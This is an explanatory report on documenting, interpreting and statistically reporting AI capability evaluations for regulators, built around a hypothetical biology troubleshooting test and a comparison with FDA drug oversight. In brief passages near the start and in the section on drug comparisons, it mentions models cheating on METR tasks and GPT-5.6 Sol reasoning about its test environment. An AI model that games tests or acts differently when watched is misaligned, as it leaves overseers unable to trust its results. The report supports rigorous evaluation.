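The rule for cheating is easy to notice because METR published the alternatives. Most such choices can't be seen in the score. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to settle a test's purpose first, because the purpose affects everything that follows, from the choice of benchmark to the scoring and reporting. METR chose software tasks to represent the ability it cared about, human working time to represent difficulty, and a 50% success rate as the level to report. It also wrote the instructions, and it believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

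Evaluators also choose whether to give every model the same prompt. The AAIMES Network recommends holding prompts constant to compare how well a particular prompt works, but adapting them to each model to find out the most that model can do. Two developers could follow this advice for different purposes and report scores that aren't comparable.

Automatic marking can change what a test measures. The AAIMES Network warns that evaluators who automate marking may drift towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily and away from the one they wanted to study. This may be why M's markers ignored the remedies, since a program can match the cause of a failure against an answer key but could not easily check whether a proposed remedy would work.

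M's score of 83 depends on interpretation, even if a submission reports only the score. The evaluators decided that these 100 questions represented laboratory troubleshooting, that a correct diagnosis was enough, and that they should test the version without safeguards.

### Data and analysis in American drug regulation

A company seeking US approval for a drug submits individual patient data from its trials along with its own analysis. Statisticians and doctors at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can rerun that analysis, try another method, and reach a different conclusion. Because the FDA does not have to rely on the company's analysis, the company is free to argue for its drug.

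The Vioxx case shows why the FDA needs both the raw results and the assumptions used to interpret them. A large trial published in 2000 found about four times as many heart attacks among patients who took Vioxx as among those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so even a reader with all its data could not tell whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. A reader who also saw the assumption about naproxen written down would have known what to test next. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial against placebo had shown an increased risk.

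The FDA has since written advice on how far to trust an AI model that a company has used to produce evidence about a drug, a question closer to AI evaluation. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (draft guidance, January 2025) recommends that companies first state the question they want to answer and then the model's **context of use**. This is the model's specific role and scope in answering the question, including whether other evidence will also be used.

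In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and an AI model predicts which trial participants are at low risk of it. Those participants go home after their dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's prediction alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the FDA rates the risk of relying on it as high. In another example, a model checks photographs of vials to see whether each contains the right volume of a drug. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium. Two models with identical accuracy could therefore need different amounts of supporting evidence.

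In the FDA's examples, the AI model produces the evidence, but here the 100-question test produces evidence about Model M, so the test is what needs a context of use. If M had scored 70 and its developer had released it without safeguards solely because of that score, an error could have been disastrous, so the developer would have needed very strong evidence that the test was sound. Weaker evidence is enough when a score of 83 only leads the developer to add safeguards, because an error would mostly mean unnecessary expense and inconvenience.

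The FDA also says that if either side finds the evidence for a model insufficient, the company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls, change its approach, or revise or drop the proposed use. M's developer would have similar options if the AI Office doubted its test. For instance, the developer could add a study of novices in a laboratory so that less depended on the 100 questions.

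The guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not finalized it. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* described it as a draft in mid-2026, Drug Discovery News listed it as pending in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, named in the draft as the contact for drugs, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI efforts.

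The idea of a clear context of use has since spread. It is one of ten principles for AI in drug development that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed on, according to EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. The FDA also uses it in a March 2026 draft on alternatives to animal testing. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) cites a warning in the agency's database of such alternatives that a method considered in one review is not necessarily approved for general use. The same caution would apply to a developer who cites a benchmark because a regulator once accepted it for another model.

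### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A company tests a drug for a stated disease, in stated patients, at a stated dose, but people can ask a general-purpose model almost anything. So although M's developer can state a context of use for its test, nobody can write a complete one for M itself. The FDA's device centre has run into this problem with medical products that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes an August discussion paper in which the centre says that exhaustive testing of such products may not be practical and that the limits of their intended use can be uncertain. The centre is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. It may also accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

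The two regulators also have different powers. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the FDA can wait for the data it wants. M's developer can release M on the day it delivers the Model Report, and the AI Office would then re-analyze the results while people were already using the model.

Another difference from drug trials is that an AI model may be able to recognise that it is being tested. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed the model reasoning about the test environment. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, complete and accurate transcripts can still misrepresent how it behaves elsewhere, much as Volkswagen's emissions readings misrepresented its cars' emissions on the road.

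Unlike the FDA, which cannot repeat a trial on thousands of patients, the AI Office can check a company's result itself. It can run M on the same 100 questions, or on 100 new ones, for a tiny fraction of the cost of such a trial. For AI, access to the model may therefore be more useful than the old outputs, provided that the regulator gets the same version and settings.

### Whether an interpretation gives false assurance

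A confident interpretation can make a regulator feel that someone has already judged the results. The danger is greater because there are no agreed standards for interpreting them. The AAIMES Network's best-practice document of July 2026 covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests, but explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. McCaslin and colleagues find little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results, and their own standard covers how clearly developers report, not whether their conclusions are right. A developer could therefore follow the best available guidance on testing and reporting and still draw a poor conclusion.

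An outside evaluator's name can add to the effect. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

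Leaving the interpretation out would not solve the problem, because the reader would supply her own. A regulator who sees only that M scored 83 and the experts 74 will probably conclude that M is better than experts at fixing failed experiments. She would be assuming that the experts worked in the right field, could look things up and had enough time. If the developer had written "M outperforms experts who could consult reference works", the regulator would know to ask whether the experts could, but given only the scores, she might not notice that she had assumed it.

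This reply gives regulators good reason to require an interpretation, but no reason to give it much weight before they have checked it. The interpretation's value depends largely on whether it could be shown to be wrong. A laboratory study could refute the claim that M helps people who can already describe what went wrong but not novices who can't, whereas "M poses an acceptable risk" is hard to test. Raw results can give false assurance too, if a regulator receives ten thousand transcripts and nobody has time to read them.

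## Recording an evaluation so that others can check it

A regulator who does not have time to read ten thousand transcripts needs a shorter document first. In a few pages, the developer can record what it tested, how it ran and scored the test, and what it left out. The record cannot show that the test was good, but someone who was not there can use it to look for mistakes.

### Existing guidance

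The most specific guidance is STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, baseline performance, and interpretation. STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity.

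The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written broader, voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for automated benchmark tests on any subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three parts of AI 800-2, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the guidance as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The AAIMES Network, whose own guidance builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the draft in July, and it is unclear whether NIST has finalised it since. NIST has also begun work on human uplift studies, which AI 800-2 does not cover. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a separate draft, SP 2400-801, until 22 February.

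ISED Canada's guidance is shorter than STREAM and applies to all kinds of evaluations. It asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which STREAM's checklist does not. STREAM asks for human baselines, predictions of near-future performance and the time staff had to interpret the results, none of which ISED Canada mentions. STREAM also includes a three-page template and a scheme for grading reports. ISED Canada expects templates to become more common but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming. Model M's developer could take fields from all of these documents.

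### Purpose and test items

The record should begin with the question that the test addresses and the threat behind it. ISED Canada also wants to know whose use the test represents, such as an ordinary customer or someone trying to misuse the model, and whether the test allows one attempt or hundreds of rewordings. A reader who knows that M answered each question only once can see that its result of 83 may understate the help it would give an attacker, who could rephrase a question until an answer worked.

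McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. M's developer had said that a score of 80 would require safeguards, but this does not automatically mean that a lower score is reassuring. If a later version scored 78 and the developer presented this as proof of safety, a reader could check whether the developer had ever claimed that a score below 80 would show the model was safe.

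The entry on test items gives their number, format, language, author and date, and whether they are public. The date helps a reader judge whether the questions could have been in the model's training data and whether any answers are outdated. ISED Canada gives the example of a question about who is prime minister of Canada. The answer to a question about a laboratory kit could also become outdated if the manufacturer changed the kit.

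A benchmark's name alone does not identify which test items were used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. A reader who compared that figure with another model's score on all of MATH would be comparing results from two different tests.

A small change in a test's format can hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols. OpenAI asked for the single correct option, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. The test's maker, SecureBio, later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct option. In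 that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

Including an example question helps most when the test is private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning.

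### Configuration and scoring

The record should give the model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, number of attempts, maximum answer length and temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. If the developer had limited M's answers to 200 words, some of its 17 failures might be unfinished answers. If the developer had run the whole test five times, a reader would need to know whether 83 was the average or the best result.

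Developers often adjust prompts before settling on a final version. The AAIMES Network tells evaluators to log each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can use this log to check whether the developer stopped looking for better prompts once it got a score it liked, and whether it tuned the prompt on the same questions it later reported. Such tuning would make the reported score higher than the model would get on other questions.

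McCaslin and colleagues say a developer that uses human graders should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If the grader is a language model, they want the developer to name the underlying model, explain any changes made to it, and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other graders. ISED Canada also asks for the prompt given to the grading model, because such a grader can repeat the same mistake and skew the score in one direction.

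A bare agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose a language model marks M's answers and a biologist re-marks 50 of them by the same rule. Both accept 40 answers and both reject seven, so they agree on 47, or 94%. But the biologist accepted 41 answers in total, so a useless grader that accepted everything would have agreed with her 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

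$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement to expect if both had accepted the same numbers of answers, but at random. Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.94, *p<sub>e</sub>* is about 0.72, and kappa is about 0.79. For the grader that accepts everything, kappa is zero.

The direction of the disagreements matters too. M's grader wrongly accepted two of the 42 answers it passed and wrongly rejected one of the eight it failed. If the grader made mistakes at the same rates on all 100 answers, M's corrected score would be about 81, just above the threshold.

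Evaluators should also say when they depart from a benchmark's usual scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that wrote AI 800-2, did this for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It noted beside its results that it had averaged scores across tasks, which differs from the official method. Without the note, a reader might have put CAISI's figure into a table of official scores.

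### Baselines and excluded runs

A baseline helps readers interpret a score. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether its level of capability was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

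Reed and colleagues' comparison also shows why the record must describe how the people were tested. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini took an easier format. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, so a reader can discount that part of the comparison.

STREAM therefore recommends reporting how the developer recruited its experts, how it encouraged them to do well, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer could make M look more dangerous by comparing it with tired students, or less dangerous by comparing it with the world's best troubleshooters. A developer that used no human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison.

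Excluded runs need their own entry, although STREAM's checklist calls only for the number of runs. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much the treatment of cheating runs can change a result, but exclusions with smaller effects matter too. If M had refused five questions and the developer had dropped them from the total, the same 83 correct answers would have given a score of 87%. The entry should state how many runs the developer started, finished and discarded, the rule for discarding runs, and the scores of the discarded runs, so that readers can see whether the exclusions favoured one conclusion.

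### Limits and conflicts of interest

Every test has limits, which its designers know best. One limit ISED Canada mentions is saturation, where most models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes them. A reader who knows a test is saturated will not take equal scores as proof that two models are equally capable.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask the developer to record any notable disagreements among its staff about what the results mean. Suppose one of M's evaluators thought that the 83 came mostly from easy questions and another thought that it understated M's ability. If the submission gave only a compromise between these views, readers would think the evaluators were more certain than they were. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for predictions about near-term performance, which a reader can later compare with the next model's results.

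The entry on conflicts of interest records who ran the test, who paid for it, and how they are connected to the developer. It helps readers decide where to check more closely, though it does not directly reveal errors. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI lists its own evaluations and the developer's self-reported results as separate sources, so readers can weigh them differently.

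### Registering the plan before the test

Pre-registration means filing a dated plan with someone outside the team before the test begins. Social scientists already do this for experiments. In the plan, the evaluators set the questions, configuration, scoring rule and threshold, and specify how they will treat refusals and failed runs. A reader can then compare what the developer planned to do with what it did.

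Suppose that M would get 83% of all such questions right in the long run. On a fresh set of 100, it would still have about a 17% chance of scoring below 80 through bad luck alone. If the developer tried several sets, the chance that at least one of them fell below the threshold would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^k,$$

where *q* is the chance for a single set and *k* is the number of sets. With five independent sets, it is about 62%. A developer who reported only the lowest result would then have a better than even chance of getting M under the threshold, although nothing about M had changed. It need not even be dishonest, since people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result. A registered plan that named all five sets would make the missing four obvious.

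The plan can also protect the developer. If the plan had already excluded incomplete runs, nobody could later accuse the developer of inventing that rule to discard a bad score.

Registering a bad test does not improve it. If M's developer planned to ignore the remedies that M suggested, registering the plan would not correct that. A developer could also run the test in private, register a plan that suited the result, and then run the test again. Evaluators also cannot foresee everything when they write a plan, such as a model cheating in a new way. Evaluators should therefore be free to change the plan, as long as they date and explain each change and keep the unplanned analyses separate from the planned ones.

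M's developer could file the plan with the AI Office or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match the plan if anyone altered it. Neither option requires a public registry.

### A record for model M

The entries below are invented, like M itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and threat | To find out whether M could help someone who has written instructions for dangerous biological work but cannot tell why an experiment has failed |
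| Meaning of the result | At 80 or above, the developer must add safeguards or hold M back; a lower score would not rule the capability out |
| Test items | 100 private short-answer questions in English, which six biologists wrote for this test |
| Model | Version 1.0, retrained to remove refusals, with all filters off |
| Settings | One attempt per question; no tools; temperature 1.0; answers of up to about 1,500 words |
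| Elicitation | The developer tried four prompts on 20 practice questions and used the best one |
| Scoring | A language model compared the cause that M named with an answer key and ignored any remedy |
| Grader check | A biologist re-marked 50 answers by the same rule and agreed on 47; kappa 0.79 |
| Result | 83 of 100 correct; 95% confidence interval 74% to 89% |
| Baseline | 12 biologists with doctorates answered 25 questions each, with internet search but no AI; average 74% |
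| Excluded runs | A server fault stopped the first run after 22 questions, 17 of them correct; the developer repeated the whole test |
| Refusals | Two, counted as wrong |
| Plan | Lodged with an outside evaluator before the test; it said that incomplete runs would not count |
| Known limits | Questions describe the failed experiment in words; remedies not marked; some answers may appear in published guides |
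| Conflicts of interest | The developer's staff ran the test; the developer paid the question writers and the experts |

A regulator could see from this record that the experts had internet search while M had no tools, so the gap between 74 and 83 may understate M's advantage. She could also see that M would have reached 85 if it had correctly answered the two questions it refused. The abandoned run had a success rate of 77%, below the threshold, but the developer discarded it under a rule it had already registered, and the replacement run gave a result less convenient for the developer. She should probably ask next for M's answers and the answer key because, according to the record, nobody checked the remedies.

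### Three developers' reports in 2025

Developers have often published much less than this. Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM existed, so they show how developers documented tests without it.

For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion. All three authors then discussed the judgements and used a majority vote to settle the few disagreements that remained. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

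The developers did better collectively than individually. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, and at least one fully met eight. But no single test came close to meeting all the criteria that applied to it:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one laboratory-protocol test; 8 of 22 for a test of long-form questions on biological risk |
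| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals. Each company could therefore have improved its report by adopting something a competitor already did. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating concretely what evidence would overturn a conclusion about the model's capabilities.

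These counts may make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship models or had said too little to compare. On the other hand, the three authors had also helped to write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good reporting. A low count shows that information is missing, but the underlying tests may still have been sound.

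### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined a much wider range of evaluations. They built a system that collects public evaluation results and flags missing information, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The results came from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions. Where a model or benchmark had several names, the system replaced them with a common one.

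They found that 96.5% of entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary test, the basic fields are only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Tests in which a model acts over many steps also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of all entries and the maximum length from 95.6%. Every entry for a multi-step test lacked the plan and the limits.

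The 96.5% measures how often a reader of the collected public record would lack a setting she needs, not the share of results that nobody could reproduce. A result with a missing field can still be correct. The developer may have given the temperature in a document that the system did not read, or left it at a default that specialists know. A complete entry also does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the test, because the basic fields leave out the hardware and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run.

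The benchmarks themselves were also sparsely documented. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 items about each one, such as its goals, intended uses and known limits. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them. Every benchmark had scores, but none had a link to a pre-registered plan.

Developers appeared to document less than outsiders. In the 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. That is a small sample compared with the 102,000 results, but it is the fairest comparison in the audit because the models and tests were the same.

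In the audit, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party, so readers can seldom compare two parties' scores. That party was often an outsider rather than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agentic results, which come from tests in which the model acts over many steps, and for 0.8% of safety results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error.

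The audit covers only public sources, so it cannot show what regulators receive. Signatories of the European Code give the AI Office a much fuller report, and Reed and colleagues note that several developers share many unpublished details with government AI institutes. The AI Office may therefore hold the missing settings for many frontier models, although outsiders cannot confirm this. California's law relies mainly on published reports, so the gap between what the state and the public see is probably smaller there.

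### What to disclose, and to whom

Since M's answers could help an attacker, its developer cannot publish everything. ISED Canada recommends matching the detail to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive sensitive material under controls, and developers get the detailed findings they need to fix weaknesses. M's developer might divide its material like this:

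| Material | AI Office | Trusted evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, score and limits | In full | In full | In full, apart from hazardous details |
| Questions and answer key | In full, on request | In full, to repeat the test | A description and one harmless example |
| M's answers | A random sample, and more on request | Those needed to check the marking | None that would help an attacker |
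| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | In full | In full, if they test safeguards | How often they worked, but not the wording |

For hazardous questions, ISED Canada suggests publishing how the questions were created and validated, perhaps with made-up examples. Reed and colleagues think developers can usually redact the dangerous parts of a real question and still show the kind of task. When they graded the 2025 reports, they gave credit for details withheld as sensitive if an outside body had vouched for them, so a developer can meet the standard without publishing dangerous details.

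Some harmless questions must stay private too, so that they don't leak into training data. Authors sometimes add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps detect such leaks, but ISED Canada does not think such measures can reliably keep public material out of training. Developers can also use a few published questions to generate many similar ones for training. ISED Canada therefore suggests withholding a large part of each test set and leaving it with an impartial third party. A much higher score on the public part than on the withheld part would suggest that the model had trained on the public questions.

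Governments have begun to support tests of this kind. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 program in which NIST tests companies' models on data the companies cannot see, starting with models that handle both images and text. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale had developed it with CAISI, which had been renamed CAISSI by the time of the release. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the data is held out so that users can trust the results.

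Outsiders cannot check a private test set for bad questions or wrong answers. The body that holds the set should therefore have it reviewed by experts who did not help write it, and should publish who reviewed it and what they found.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has proposed tiers for reporting biological evaluations, in which more sensitive details go to fewer recipients. Tiers work only if readers know when something has been left out. If M's public summary does not mention a study of novices in a laboratory, the developer may have withheld the study, found it irrelevant or never run it. A proposal from April 2026 would have developers explain every category of evidence they omit. If M's developer had not run the study, it would have to say so and give the reason, such as a lack of time before release, and the AI Office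 could decide whether that reason was good enough.

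## Stating how uncertain a result is

Model M's score of 83% has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, which includes the developer's threshold of 80%. A regulator who relies on that interval needs to know how the developer calculated it and what assumptions the developer made, because it leaves out some of the largest errors a test can have.

### The interval around one score

Evaluators who report an interval mostly use the normal approximation, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true rate.) For M this gives 76% to 90%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the method on simulated tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the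 Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the score as a fraction, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For M, *p̂* is 0.83 and *n* is 100, so the interval is (0.849 ± 0.076) / 1.038, or about 74% to 89%.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. If M's true rate were 80%, its scores on sets of 100 questions would typically vary by about four points, so a score of 83 would be unremarkable. A score of 83 would be very unlikely if the true rate were 70%.

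The 95% is roughly how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if evaluators repeated the test with many fresh sets of questions. To calculate the probability that M's true rate is above the threshold, they need a Bayesian calculation, which requires an assumption, made before the test, about how likely each possible true rate is. If they assume every rate is equally likely, 83 correct answers give about a three in four chance that M's true rate is above 80%.

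On a test of this size, any score from 73 to 87 has an interval that includes 80. The AAIMES Network suggests power analysis, which calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference. If M's true rate is 83%, the developer would need about 1,350 questions to have an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely above 80%. Few developers could get experts to write that many private questions, which is one reason to set a safety margin below the threshold.

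### What the interval leaves out

The interval reflects chance variation in which questions M received and in how it answered them, but not faults that would affect every set of questions in the same way.

The interval of 74% to 89% would not reveal contamination, for example. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions had appeared in published guides and M answered all 20 from memory. M would then have got 63 of the other 80 right, or 79%, which is below the threshold.

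Tuning prompts on the test questions can also make the score too high, and weak elicitation can make it too low. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval around the score but would not correct the error from weak elicitation.

Six biologists wrote M's questions, so the "questions of the same kind" that the interval covers are at best other questions they might have written. We can infer little from the interval about results on the problems a novice would bring.

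### These questions or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a score can measure. **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on all potential questions like them. An attacker is unlikely to ask M the same 100 questions, so the developer's threshold should apply to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the developer only wants to know whether an update has changed M's performance on this test.

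They need different intervals because they involve different kinds of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to separate them:

$$SE^2 = \frac{V_q + V_a/K}{n}$$

*SE* is the standard error, *V<sub>q</sub>* is how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, *V<sub>a</sub>* is how much its answers to the same question vary on average, *K* is the number of times it answers each question, and *n* is the number of questions. The whole formula applies to generalized accuracy. The formula for benchmark accuracy omits *V<sub>q</sub>* because the questions stay the same.

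Suppose M always got the same 83 questions right and the same 17 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 83%, with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be from about 74% to 89%. In a summary with the same title as the report, NIST notes that the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider class of questions.

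Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. They used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). When the regression's assumptions held, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower intervals.

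The regression also revealed problems that an average would hide. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. But on the table problems, their answers to any one question were more consistent, and their success varied more from question to question, than on the argument problems.

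Evaluators have to disclose the extra assumptions behind these narrower intervals, though they can check some of them. M's developer has one run of one model on 100 questions, far less data than Keller and colleagues had, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The Wilson formula assumes that the result on each question is independent of the others. Many tests break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, a similar correction nearly doubled the standard error.

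If every group has the same number of questions, a rough correction is to replace *n* with an effective number of questions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose M's test described 20 failed experiments and asked five questions about each, with a correlation of 0.3. The 100 questions would then be worth about 45 independent ones, and M's interval would widen to about 70% to 91%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for groups were unreliable on small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every size.

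Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. If M took the test ten times and got 830 of 1,000 answers right, treating these as 1,000 separate questions would give an interval from just over 80% to 85%. M would appear to have cleared the threshold, even though the test contains only 100 questions. Miller proposes averaging the scores for each question first, then calculating the standard error across questions.

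Running each question more than once reduces uncertainty when a model's answers vary. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs halve it. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

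Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, unless evaluators want to study the model at that temperature, because the change can shift the average score and even increase the variation between questions. It may not make the answers steadier either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs because of the computing infrastructure, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

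### Comparing two scores

Suppose another model scores 87% on M's test. Its interval, about 79% to 92%, overlaps M's. ISED Canada uses the same two scores to warn that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. The warning is right in this case, but checking whether two intervals overlap is not a proper test of whether the models differ.

For two independent results, the standard error of the difference is

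$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

For scores of 83 and 87, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +14 points. The interval includes zero, so the model that scored 87 may not be better.

If the second model had scored 93, its interval would be about 86% to 97%, which still overlaps M's 74% to 89%. But the interval for the difference would be about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap is too strict because it in effect adds the two standard errors, as if both scores were likely to be wrong in opposite directions at once. The formula adds their squares instead, which accounts for this being unlikely. A developer who relied on overlap could report "no significant change" between two versions of M when the change was significant.

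When both models answer the same questions, a **paired comparison** is usually more precise. The evaluator takes the difference on each question, so that a hard question that defeats both models no longer adds noise. Miller gives the standard error as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The more they agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

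Suppose M and the second model answered the same 400 questions and got 332 and 348 right, again 83% and 87%. Without pairing, the interval for the difference is about −1 to 9 points. If the second model alone answered 28 questions correctly and M alone answered 12, the paired interval is about 1 to 7 points, which shows a real difference.

Pairing does not make up for having very little evidence, though. If the second model got everything M got on the original 100 questions and four more, the paired formula would give an interval of about 0.1 to 7.9 points, which narrowly excludes zero. But only four questions distinguish the models, and if the two were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance of the same model getting all four right. With so few disagreements, the evaluator should use an exact test or the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. In either case,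 a regulator who wants to check the comparison needs the results for each question, not just the two totals.

The AAIMES Network says that human baselines should also be statistically robust. The 300 answers in M's human baseline came from only 12 experts. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, their average of 74% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The interval for M's nine-point lead would then run from about −1 to 19, so the developer could not be confident that M outperforms such experts.

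### No successes in 20 attempts

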